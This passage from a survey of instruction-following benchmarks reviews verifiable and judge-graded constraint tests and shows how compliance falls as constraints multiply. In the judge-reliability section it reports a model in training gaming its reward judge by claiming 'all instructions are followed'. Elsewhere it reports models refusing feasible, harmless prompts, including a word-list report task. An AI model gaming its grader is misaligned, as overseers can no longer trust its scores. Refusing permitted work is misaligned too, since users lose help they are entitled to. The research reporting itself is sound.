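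Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and verifiers to train models with GRPO and with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Starting from the aligned Tülu model, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7%. On IFBench, the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts. In this experiment, nearly all of GRPO's advantage was on the types of constraint used in training.

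The trained Qwen2.5-7B assistant scored 71.7% on IFBench when the constraint came later in the conversation, as a request to rewrite an existing answer, compared with 45.9% when it came with the original request. The model had trained only on prompts that gave the request and the constraint together. Starting from a finished text may help the model concentrate on the constraint, since it has already dealt with the request. Users whose first attempt fails may therefore benefit from asking for a revision.

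This training can also make the answers themselves worse, because the verifiers reward nothing except the constraints.

### Constraints built from a grammar

IFEval and IFBench each depend on a list of constraints that somebody wrote by hand, and developers can train on any published list. *LexInstructEval* (2025) instead generates constraints from a small grammar. Every constraint is a triplet of a procedure, a relation and a value. The procedure finds a part of the answer, the relation states how to compare it, and the value is what to compare it with. "The response must contain exactly 5 sentences" becomes

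⟨ (sentence, #), =, 5 ⟩,

where # means "count". The verifier splits the answer into sentences, counts them and checks whether the result equals 5.

Procedures can have several steps. The grammar can express the rule that the last sentence of every paragraph must start with "However" as

⟨ (paragraph, @) → (sentence, @−1) → (word, @1), equal, "However" ⟩.

Here @ selects every paragraph, @−1 the last sentence and @1 the first word. The answer fails if any paragraph breaks the rule. The grammar also excludes meaningless combinations, such as checking whether a sentence's text is greater than 5.

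The benchmark has 2,475 instructions, about half in English and half in Chinese. Templates turned the triplets into ordinary sentences, which human experts then reviewed. The verifier's results matched the experts' judgements in 97% of a sample of 500 cases. The remaining disagreements, about 15, suggest that even these checks involve some judgement.

OpenAI's o3 did best in 2025, with a strict score of 70.2%, followed by three of the company's other reasoning models. The next best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 50.9%, and GPT-4.1 scored 34.9%. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 22.7% and the 72-billion-parameter model scored 25.6%. *LexInstructEval* credits training in reasoning for the highest scores, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored slightly below the ordinary Qwen2.5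 models of the same size, so OpenAI's models may have had some other advantage.

For both o3 and DeepSeek-R1, nesting a constraint one level deeper, such as going from a sentence to a word within it, usually lowered the score more than adding another simple constraint. Test writers can therefore make constraints harder without making them bizarre. For example, an editor might ask a writer to "start the last sentence of each paragraph with 'However'".

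### Where IFBench stands in 2026

IFBench scores have risen since GPT-4.1 scored 38.7%. Ai2 (2026), which developed the test, published results from Artificial Analysis, a firm that independently tests AI models. In May 2026, xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, and three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. One of these, Claude Opus 4.7, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, though, which is the firm's combined score for general ability.

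Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis argues in Ai2's article that laboratories put most of their later training into coding and tool use, which rarely improves a model's skill at following complex instructions. This explanation is plausible and fits the large gains from training on constraints directly, but confirming it would require the laboratories' training data.

Ai2 presented IFBench as a test that had not saturated. About a month later, on 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index "due to saturation", explaining that it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. This is surprising, because more than 24 points separated Grok 4.20 from the best Claude model in May. The leading scores, however, have barely changed. Grok 4.3 leads *IFBench Benchmark*, a results page that Artificial Analysis still maintains, with 83.3%, only 0.4 points above May's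 best score. Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 follow with 82.9% each.

The test still shows clear differences among smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a report published in November on a new model, lists scores of 73.7% for that model, 73.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 59.9% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The DeepSeek and GLM models score within about a point of each other on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

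*Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, now lists IFBench among additional evaluations that don't count towards the firm's index. Version 5 of the index, announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), has nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and none is devoted to constraints that a program can check. The closest is probably GDP.pdf, which tests models on questions about long professional documents and gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion in a rubric. A language model grades the answers, and the best score is 33%.

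## Constraints that need a judge

Some constraints, such as using a sceptical tone or writing for a ten-year-old, need a judge model because no program can check them. A program can measure sentence length or search for words such as "allegedly", but short sentences can still confuse a child, and a review can be sceptical without using any of the words the program searches for.

Researchers turn the instruction into a rubric of yes-or-no questions. The judge answers each question, and a formula combines the answers into a score. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench instead ask the judge for one verdict on the whole response.

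### Turning an instruction into questions

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides 2,250 such questions for 500 instructions. One instruction is to write ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, and then a two-sentence summary. The benchmark splits this instruction into eight questions, such as whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether the summary captures their key points. If even one review has two sentences, the answer to the question about review length is "no".

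Some questions are too vague for their answers to be very informative. About half of the instructions come from an older collection, and one of these asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. A judge has to decide whether the questionnaire is "helpful", a word people understand differently. The researchers wrote the other 248 instructions themselves, with about six questions each, and kept revising until two experts agreed that every question was clear and covered a single requirement.

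"Could a ten-year-old follow it?" is vague in the same way, so a researcher might ask separately about sentences and vocabulary. The table shows how a strict judge grades the compliant explanation of teenage sleep on these separate questions.

| Question | Checked by | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give a real reason why teenagers need more sleep? | judge model | yes: they are still growing |
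| Is it at most 60 words long? | verifier | yes |
| Does it avoid the word "brain"? | verifier | yes |
| Are the sentences simple enough for a ten-year-old? | judge model | yes |
| Does it explain any term a ten-year-old might not know? | judge model | no: "body clock" |

A more lenient judge might accept "body clock" because the rest of the sentence makes the meaning fairly clear, and would then give the answer full marks. Splitting the question shows what the two judges disagree about, although the parts still require judgement.

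### Combining the verdicts

InFoBench pools all the questions. If r_ij is 1 when the answer to instruction i gets a "yes" on question j, and m_i is the number of questions for that instruction, then

score = (sum of all r_ij) / (sum of all m_i).

This rate is calculated per constraint, so the sleep explanation counts as four out of five. A GPT-4 model from November 2023 scored 89.4%, and Vicuna-13B scored 78.4%. All six models that Qin and colleagues tested did best on content and style and worst on numbers and linguistic rules. Either style is easier to get right than a word count, or the judge, an earlier GPT-4, graded style more leniently.

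Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CFBench*, average within each instruction before averaging across instructions:

score = average over i of (constraints met in instruction i / constraints in instruction i).

Suppose a model meets both constraints in one prompt and four of eight in another. The pooled rate is 6/10, or 60%, but the average of the two prompts' rates is 75%, because pooling gives more weight to prompts with more constraints.

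CFBench's constraints come largely from real use. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues started with 800,000 queries to chat services and more than 300,000 items from language-processing tasks. They had GPT-4 extract about 5,000 distinct constraints, which experts sorted into ten categories. The test has 1,000 Chinese instructions with about four constraints each. One category consists of constraints that contradict each other. IFEval removed such contradictions, but CFBench kept them because real users often write them. Many models did poorly on this category.

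Users also care about some constraints more than others, so CFBench labels each one primary or secondary. An answer that misses any primary constraint fails. Otherwise, if A is the share of secondary constraints it meets, the answer passes when

0.5 + 0.5 · A > 0.8,

which means that it must meet more than 60% of them. If the reason and the word limit are the primary constraints on the sleep explanation, it meets two of the three secondary ones, scores 0.83 and passes. Under an all-pass rule, the same answer would fail because of "body clock". DeepSeek-R1, the best model on CFBench, met 90.8% of constraints on average, passed 78.3% of the prompts under the priority rule and met every constraint in 69.9%. The researchers based the 0.8 threshold on user feedback, and a different threshold would give different scores.

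*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how many constraints a model can handle before it starts to fail, which none of these rates shows. It adds one constraint at a time to a simple request, from level 1, with one constraint, to level 5, with five. For example, "How did US states get their names?" becomes a request for an answer in the style of Shakespeare, and then for one that also has a touch of humour. The model answers each version afresh. Its score for a request is the number of consecutive levels, starting from level 1, at which it met all the constraints, and the benchmark averages this score over all the requests. A model that passes every level except level 3 therefore scores 2.

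GPT-4 averaged 3.3 levels in 2023, and LLaMA2-Chat-70B averaged 2.1. GPT-4's all-pass rate fell from 84.7% with one constraint to 61.9% with five. When GPT-4 failed at one level, it also failed at the higher levels in only 42.2% of cases, so the average of 3.3 isn't a firm limit, and many of its early failures had little to do with the number of constraints.

Some constraints matter only if the model has done something else correctly first. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, present ComplexBench, which has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 questions. In one example, the model must describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the Mona Lisa, so a graceful description in English is useless. ComplexBench handles such cases by making some questions depend on others:

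final verdict on q = (verdict on q) × (verdicts on all the questions that q depends on).

Each verdict is 0 or 1, so if one step fails, every step that depends on it also scores 0. When people chose the better of two answers or called a tie, scores using this dependency rule matched their choice 61.4% of the time, compared with 57.4% without the rule and 51.2% when the judge gave each answer a single mark out of ten.

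GPT-4 scored 88.1% on instructions whose constraints applied together, 76.6% on those with steps in sequence and 67.5% on those that combined sequences with choices. The formula causes part of this drop, because the second step in a sequence counts only if the first also passes. If a model passes each of two steps 90% of the time, independently, it scores 90% on the first and 81% on the second, for an average of 85.5%.

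A model can also choose the right branch by luck. In instructions with two branches, the annotators made the first branch correct about 70% of the time, so Wen, Ke and colleagues added versions with different conditions to make each branch correct equally often. They counted a success only if a model got every version of an instruction right. GPT-4 succeeded on 14.9% of the instructions in which one choice was nested inside another.

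### Long conversations and agents

Constraints often come from earlier in a conversation or from a system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave in a product. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests both. Experts wrote 1,645 dialogues and a rubric of up to 20 criteria for each. In one dialogue, the user wants a guide to hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric requires the guide to list five to eight hikes in order of length, give times in a set format, and replace two trails from the previous version. An answer passes only if the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, finds that it meets every criterion.

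In November 2025, GPT-5 had the highest all-pass rate at 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63.8%. GPT-5 did better on single requests (86.9%) than on instructions carried over from earlier turns (73.9%) or given in a system prompt (72.8%). All these models have successors, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 perform. The prompts were also unusually difficult, because the experts kept only those on which a model had already failed.

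The all-pass rule makes the results sensitive to the judge's mistakes. The dialogues have between seven and eight criteria on average. If a judge had an independent 3% chance of wrongly rejecting each criterion an answer met, a perfect answer to a prompt with eight criteria would pass only 78% of the time, which is about GPT-5's score of 77.9%. Missed violations raise scores instead, so nobody can tell from the score alone how often GPT-5 really failed.

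Agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, tend to have even longer instructions. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng et al., 2025) collects 707 instructions from 50 agent applications, including the coding assistant Cursor. The system prompts are real, but GPT-4o drafted the user queries and people rewrote them. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. The constraints specify, for example, which tools an agent may use and how it should format a tool's inputs. Some checks combine a judge model with a program. To test whether an abstract has at least 100 words, the model finds the abstract in the answer and the program counts its words.

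In May 2025, no model fully met even 30% of the instructions. QwQ-32B had the highest all-pass rate, meeting every constraint in 27.2% of instructions. o1-mini fully met only about two fewer instructions, and it met the largest share of individual constraints, 59.8%. Its failures must have clustered in certain instructions, because if it had met each constraint independently 59.8% of the time, it would have met all of them in only about 0.2% of instructions with 12 constraints. All-pass rates were close to zero for every model on instructions longer than 6,000 words.

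The models had particular trouble with conditional constraints, such as having to include a keyword if the answer exceeds 100 words. o1-mini scored 37.5% on these, compared with 59.8% on constraints without a condition. Qi and colleagues retested four models on the conditional constraints they had failed, with the conditions removed. The models then succeeded in more than 30% of cases, which suggests that in those cases they could follow the rule but had not detected that it applied. These models are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

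### How reliable the judges are

Qin and colleagues had three experts grade five models' answers to 50 instructions, which took 24 hours of work and cost about $1,416. GPT-4 graded the same answers in an hour for $19.40 and agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 89% of the questions. But its 11% error rate, which rose to 13% on the harder instructions, is large compared with the gaps between many models.

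A judge that favors polished writing may overlook a violation. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called LLMBar to measure this. It has 419 pairs of answers, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. For some pairs, the researchers matched a weak model's answer to the instruction with a better-written answer to a similar but different instruction. Experts agreed on the right choice 94% of the time.

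With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the 319 deceptive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose to 80.8% with a list of rules, such as giving priority to whether an answer carries out the instruction, and to 82.8% when GPT-4 also wrote its own criteria and a reference answer before judging. ChatGPT did worse than guessing on the deceptive pairs, largely because the researchers had discarded most candidate pairs that it judged correctly.

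Strong models have since come close to the maximum on LLMBar. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, in which the judge ranks several answers to each of 842 instructions. A single model wrote all the answers to a given instruction, so that they would differ little in style. Scripts or trained students labelled which constraints each answer met. One answer ranks above another only if it meets all the constraints that the other meets and at least one more.

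One instruction asks for a meaningful sentence of at least eight words that uses at most ten different letters, along with a list of those letters. Wen, Niu and colleagues show several replies:

- "I see three green trees in the street", with a correct list, meets every constraint.
- "The small cat sleeps on the warm mat", with a correct list, uses 13 letters.
- "She sees bees at the tree" has only six words and no list.

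The first reply ranks above the other two. The second and third can't be ranked against each other, because each meets a constraint that the other breaks.

The table shows results for some of the 22 judges. F1 combines how often a judge's verdicts of a given type are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The ranking columns give Kendall correlations, where 1 means the judge's order matches the correct one and 0 means the two are unrelated. In one version, the judge answered a separate question for each constraint, and in the other it compared whole answers in pairs.

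| Judge | F1, constraint met | F1, constraint broken | Ranking, separate questions | Ranking, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.897 | 0.628 | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 | 0.048 |

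The judges' high scores in the first column are misleading because the answers meet about three quarters of the constraints. A judge that always answered "yes" would score roughly 0.85 there and zero in the next column, and Qwen 2.5 72B did little better. People scored only 0.744 on broken constraints, so some of the errors probably come from cases that are hard to decide.

Judge models miss violations, and their rankings got worse as instructions had more constraints and as the answers came from stronger models. This is a serious objection to them, because people now want to use them under those conditions. Judges also had the most trouble with constraints on style and situation, which programs can't check. A high score on a long rubric could therefore be partly due to missed violations.

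Defenders of the method can reply that narrow questions are still easier to judge than overall quality. When the three experts in Qin and colleagues' study compared models using marks from 1 to 5, their agreement was 0.284, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. With yes-or-no questions, it was 0.532. The experts always gave the overall marks first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the answers a second time.

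Judge models show a similar pattern. On 100 cases from FollowBench, GPT-4 agreed with experts 88% of the time when it considered each constraint and could see how the instruction had grown, and 79% when it saw only the final instruction. When it gave an overall mark out of ten, with anything above five counted as a pass, agreement fell to 67%. A cut-off of five is crude, so the last comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

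IF-RewardBench supports the reply only in part. All nine general models that judged both ways did better on average with separate questions. But on single requests, comparing whole answers worked slightly better for Gemini 3 Flash (0.589 against 0.561) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.397 against 0.359). Separate questions helped most where the constraints were spread over a conversation or a system prompt. With system prompts, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.415 with separate questions and 0.208 when comparing whole answers. A judge comparing whole answers has to find the constraints itself, so having them listed seems to account for much of the benefit.

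People checked the lists of criteria in IF-RewardBench, but in practice a model often writes such lists and may leave something out. He et al. trained a model to write rubrics, and its criteria matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.790.

Researchers can reduce the judge's errors by giving it less to do. In ComplexBench, 17% of the questions had a definite rule, such as a count or a keyword. GPT-4 agreed with people on 82.0% of these when it judged them alone, and agreement rose to 95.4% when GPT-4 only picked out the relevant passage and a program checked it. On the other questions, GPT-4 agreed with people 86.3% of the time. Reasoning and repeated judgments can help with questions of this kind. In IF-RewardBench, the ranking score of the open model GLM-4.6 fell from 0.422 to 0.284 without reasoning and rose to 0.484 when it took the majority of seven verdicts.

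A judge's errors matter even more when its verdicts are also the reward in training. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model they were training misled the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. They trained a better judge and added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF then rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. A different model, o3-mini, graded that test, so the gain is unlikely to come only from tricks that worked on the training judge. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%.

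## Many constraints at once, and the same constraint reworded

An online shop may need product descriptions that stay under 200 characters, begin with the brand name, leave out the price and use British spelling. A description that meets only three of these conditions still needs revision, so the most relevant measure for the shop is the all-pass rate, the share of prompts for which the answer meets every constraint. This rate can be low even when the per-constraint rate, the share of individual constraints met, is high.

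Suppose a model meets each of k constraints with probability p, and its success on one has no bearing on its success on another. Then

all-pass rate = pᵏ.

If a model satisfies each of ten constraints 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it will satisfy all ten in about 60% of prompts (0.95¹⁰). That rate would rise to 95% if all the failures fell in the same 5% of prompts.

Small differences in p also have large effects. If failures are independent, the all-pass rate drops below half at 7 constraints when p is 90%, at 14 when p is 95%, and at 69 when p is 99%.

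### From one constraint to twelve

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured this decay in 15 models. Her benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has 36 types of constraint, all checkable by a program. They include writing an exact number of words, sentences or paragraphs, ordering sentences by length, avoiding certain letters, using tables, and hiding a message in the first letters of the sentences.

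For each prompt, a program draws between one and twelve constraints, rejects combinations that contradict each other, shuffles the rest and attaches them to a topic. One example asks for a short essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The ranges for numbers such as word counts don't depend on how many constraints a prompt has, so the individual constraints don't get harder as more are added.

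Averaged over the models, the per-constraint rate for k constraints closely followed

72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹.

Each added constraint therefore cut the rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the results for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The all-pass rate fell much faster, from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and below 2% with eleven.

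Here are the per-constraint rates of six models, in per cent, and the number of constraints at which each model's all-pass rate first dropped below half.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | All-pass rate below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 90.5 | 80.2 | 53.0 | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9 | 83.5 | 66.3 | 37.2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 59.6 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 4 |
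| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8 | 28.0 | 12.1 | 11.6 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 11.8 | 1 |

Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three constraints or fewer. But these constraints are hard. The average model failed 29% of the time with only one to meet, so it would take more conditions like the online shop's to bring the models below half.

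Each added constraint lowered compliance with structural constraints about twice as much as with lexical ones (those about particular words and letters), relative to compliance with each kind alone. Models nearly always produced the right number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so in only 40% of all the prompts that asked for it. They avoided a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 90% of the time across all prompts that included it. A model can leave out a word without keeping track of anything else, but a paragraph count depends on the whole answer.

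Vasileva argues that models understand the fast-decaying constraints but can't keep to them from start to finish. Her evidence is a second score that gives partial credit. For example, a 48-word answer scores 0.96 when the target is 50 words. Constraints with a large gap between this score and the strict pass rate tended to decay faster (correlation −0.58). The gap also has a simpler explanation, since an answer can come close to a required word count but can hardly come close to including a particular word.

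She also wrote 444 prompts that no answer could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". No model passed any of them, which is a useful check on the verifiers. When a prompt required a word and banned a letter in it, models included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter.

### Whether the failures are independent

Vasileva concludes that failures on different constraints are nearly independent, so multiplying the success rates for each constraint mostly accounts for the collapse. For each pair of constraints, she measured how strongly failure on one went with failure on the other, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always fail together. The average was 0.067.

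But multiplying the average rates underestimates how often models meet every constraint. With eight constraints, models met about 41% of them on average, and 0.41⁸ is just under 0.1%. They met all eight 5.7% of the time, about 70 times as often.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over models of very different ability. GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints in prompts with eight, so if its chances of meeting each one were independent, it would meet all eight 17.1% of the time. The same calculation gives 3.7% for Claude 4.7 Opus and close to zero for most of the others. The average of these predictions across the 15 models is 1.5%, far above the 0.1% predicted from the average per-constraint rate, because one strong model accounts for most of the 1.5% while the weak models pull down the average rate.

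Constraints of unequal difficulty can have the same effect within a single model. If a model meets 95% of the constraints in half of its prompts and 65% in the other half, it averages 80%. With eight independent constraints per prompt, it would meet all eight in 66% of the easy prompts and 3% of the hard ones, or about 35% overall. Raising the average to the eighth power gives only 17%. This difference arises only if easy constraints end up in the same prompts. A purely random draw would spread them out, but the screening for contradictions rejected up to 98% of combinations, so the remaining ones are no longer a random mixture.

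A difference also remains for individual models. GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of constraints in prompts with six, which would give an all-pass rate of 40% if failures were independent, but it passed at least half of these prompts. Claude 4.7 Opus passed at least half of the prompts with five constraints, compared with the 33% expected if failures were independent. So either some prompts were much easier than others, or a model that broke one constraint tended to break several.

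Constraints in the same prompt can fail together. An answer with the wrong number of sentences fails both a sentence-count requirement and a requirement to hide a message using one sentence per letter. Even weak correlations add up, because eight constraints form 28 pairs. For a model that meets 41% of constraints, a correlation of 0.067 raises the predicted chance of meeting all eight from just under 0.1% to 0.5%, according to the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated successes.

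Vasileva's own comparison of actual and predicted success is hard to use here. For prompts with one constraint, it puts actual success 26 points above the rate predicted by assuming that constraints fail independently, but that assumption can't matter when there is only one constraint. The predicted rates probably average over prompts of every size, which makes them too low for short prompts. She is still right that making each constraint more reliable raises the all-pass rate, whether or not failures are independent. But an all-pass rate estimated from a published average could be wrong by a factor of 70.

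### Missing tags, refusals and short budgets

The prompts also told models to put the answer between two tags so that the program could find it. Twelve of the models did so at least 90% of the time, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did so only 73% of the time, Kimi K2.6 67% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 47%. When the tags were missing, the program checked the entire response, including any reasoning or introduction around the essay. An essay with exactly the 50 words required would then fail because the program also counted the surrounding text.

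Leaving out the tags is itself a failure to follow instructions, as Vasileva notes, but this single failure can count against many constraints at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro have a similar problem, since they refused to attempt about half of the possible prompts they failed.

The per-constraint rates of these five models also fell fastest. Without them, the average rate falls from 69.5% with one constraint to 50.8% with eight, a loss of about 4% per added constraint instead of 8%. This difference makes the 0.922 in Vasileva's formula a doubtful estimate of how fast models lose the ability itself. The difference doesn't prove that tags and refusals caused the steep declines, because a model may refuse when it has too many constraints to meet.

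The token limit also affects results. Claude 4.7 Opus ranked tenth with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response and second with 16,384, because its reasoning had been using up the space for the answer. With a higher limit, DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold rose from three constraints to five.

### Planning, checking and trying again

Vasileva found that telling three models to write a plan before answering made no consistent difference compared with an equally long prompt that didn't ask for one. A plan should have helped if the models were failing because they went about the task in a disorganised way.

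Having a model check and revise its own answer raised the all-pass rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and nothing for Claude 4.7 Opus. Allowing five attempts helped more, raising the rate by 22 to 24 points at best, but independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. If attempts were independent, a model that passes 20% of the time would succeed at least once in five tries in 67% of cases. The five answers almost always differed, but a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. Retries moved the half-pass threshold by only one or two constraints, and they help a user only if there is a way to identify the successful answer.

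### Ten constraints on the same request

IFEval can't cleanly show the effect of adding constraints, because its prompts with three constraints contain different requests from its prompts with one. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) kept the request fixed by writing ten versions of each of 216 IFEval requests, with one to ten constraints. They drew the constraints from 15 types and combined only types that don't conflict.

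GPT-4o's all-pass rate fell from 94% with one constraint to 21% with ten. Its per-constraint rate fell only from 94% to 85%, according to figures that Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, takes from the same experiments. Multiplying the 85% rate across ten constraints predicts an all-pass rate of 20%, close to the actual 21%. Using the 94% rate for constraints tested alone predicts 54%, which is far too high. Across six models, Harada and colleagues found that multiplying the rates for constraints tested alone gave an average error of 34 points at ten constraints. The error was 2 points when they used rates measured with the constraints given together.

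So a constraint becomes harder to meet when others accompany it, even before the success rates are multiplied together. The clearest example comes from a second benchmark by the same researchers, in which models write short programs that must follow up to six style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule, and 20% of the time when all six applied. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 97% and 2%. Another rule requires a licence notice in every file, and the notice may account for some of the long lines. The programs still worked about as often as before.

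Judge models miss much of this decline. On prompts with ten constraints, the all-pass rate was 65.7% when GPT-4o judged the answers and 21.3% when the program checked them. With five constraints, the rates were 81.5% and 57.4%. A judge that overlooks a small share of violations will pass many answers that break only one constraint out of ten, so its error grows along with the decline that the test is supposed to measure.

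A logistic regression fitted to prompts with up to nine constraints, using only the number of constraints as input, predicted how often all the constraints would be met in prompts with ten. Its average error was 3 percentage points. A company could test its own prompts with a few different numbers of constraints and estimate the rate for slightly more, as long as the new constraints resemble the old ones.

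### Twenty constraints, some of them contradictory

Real prompts can contain contradictory instructions, so in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew up to 20 constraints at random from a pool of 22 and kept any that conflicted. With one constraint per prompt, each of the three models they tested followed about 96% of its constraints. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

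No model could have scored 100%, because some of the constraints contradict each other. For example, 82% of prompts with 20 constraints include both a limit of at most 50 words and a minimum of 150. Of the 231 possible pairs of constraints, 15 are impossible to satisfy together, and nine of those involve the requirement for valid JSON, which rules out headings and bullet points. A model could avoid all 15 conflicts by ignoring four constraints (JSON, lower-case letters, a code block around the answer and one of the word limits). It would then meet about 82% of the constraints in an average 20-constraint prompt, so it is fairer to compare Claude Sonnet 4.6's 60% with 82% than with 100%.

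In one example with eight constraints, GPT-5-mini met the requirement for valid JSON but broke four other constraints as a result, including one requiring a heading called "Assumptions".

Anand and Chattaraj also found that constraints can interfere with each other even when they are logically compatible. About 12% of the possible pairs failed together much more often than the separate rates predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could write exactly five bullet points or a section of assumptions every time, but never both. Vasileva found only one pair out of 601 with a negative connection, but she had already excluded many incompatible pairs. Anand and Chattaraj kept them and tested each pair on its own. Vasileva's result applies to screened constraints, and most system prompts have not been screened.

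Interference between constraints doesn't fully explain the scores, even in the unscreened prompts. GPT-5-mini had the fewest pairwise conflicts of the three models but the lowest score with 20 constraints. Its weakness also depended on the task. When asked to write code instead of advice, it met 44% of the 20 constraints, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anand and Chattaraj had a model reorganise the constraints into a checklist, with a note on which to prefer when two conflicted. For prompts with eight to 20 constraints, this raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but had no reliable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Adding filler text or reordering the constraints barely helped the two weaker models.

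### Hundreds of constraints

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested models on up to 500 constraints in one prompt. Its benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes every word on a list, and each word counts as one instruction. With 500 words on the list, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Models were more likely to include words near the start of the list. According to Kutomanov, this bias was strongest at 150 to 200 words and faded at the highest numbers, where models left out words from all parts of the list.

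In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* described a rerun with newer models, several of which included all 500 words. The company, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find the new limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when given about 750 and missed nearly half when given 2,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words it was given, up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000.

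At those lengths, models often failed by not completing the report rather than by forgetting particular terms. GPT-5.5 sometimes began the report and then explained that it couldn't fit in thousands of exact terms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used its whole budget on reasoning and delivered little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that Arize had to remove words that might look dangerous in combination. The exact limits are uncertain because there were few runs, only 92 in total for GPT-5.5, but the improvement over 2025 is too large to be due to chance.

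Kutomanov tried to build a test in which only the number of constraints changes. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. A program can determine the correct output at every position. Kutomanov estimated from 642,430 replacements that GPT-4o mini can follow 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, that number fell to 18 or 19. Even at 95% accuracy, a text with 37 independent replacements would be entirely correct only 15% of the time.

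*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) applied the stricter measure to prompts with between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules concern the structure of the essay, such as its number of paragraphs and its closing sentence, and the rest are words to include or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a perfect answer 93.8% of the time with ten rules, 23.8% with 40, and never with 80. The other four models were also at or near zero by 80 rules, whether the rules came as a list, a table or ordinary prose.

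If failures were independent, a slight drop in per-rule reliability, from 99.4% to 96.5%, would be enough to explain Claude Sonnet 5's fall from 93.8% to 23.8%. A user who checked rules one at a time would see little change.

### Why the limits differ

These tests put the limit anywhere between two constraints and 5,000.

| Source | What counts as a constraint | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
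| Vasileva | mixed rules for one essay, screened for contradictions | all-pass | GPT-5.5 falls below 50% at 7 |
| Harada and colleagues | compatible rules from IFEval | all-pass | GPT-4o scores 21% at 10 |
| Eliav | five structural rules, otherwise words | all-pass | Claude Sonnet 5 scores 24% at 40 |
| Anand and Chattaraj | mixed rules, some contradictory | per-constraint | Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 60% at 20 |
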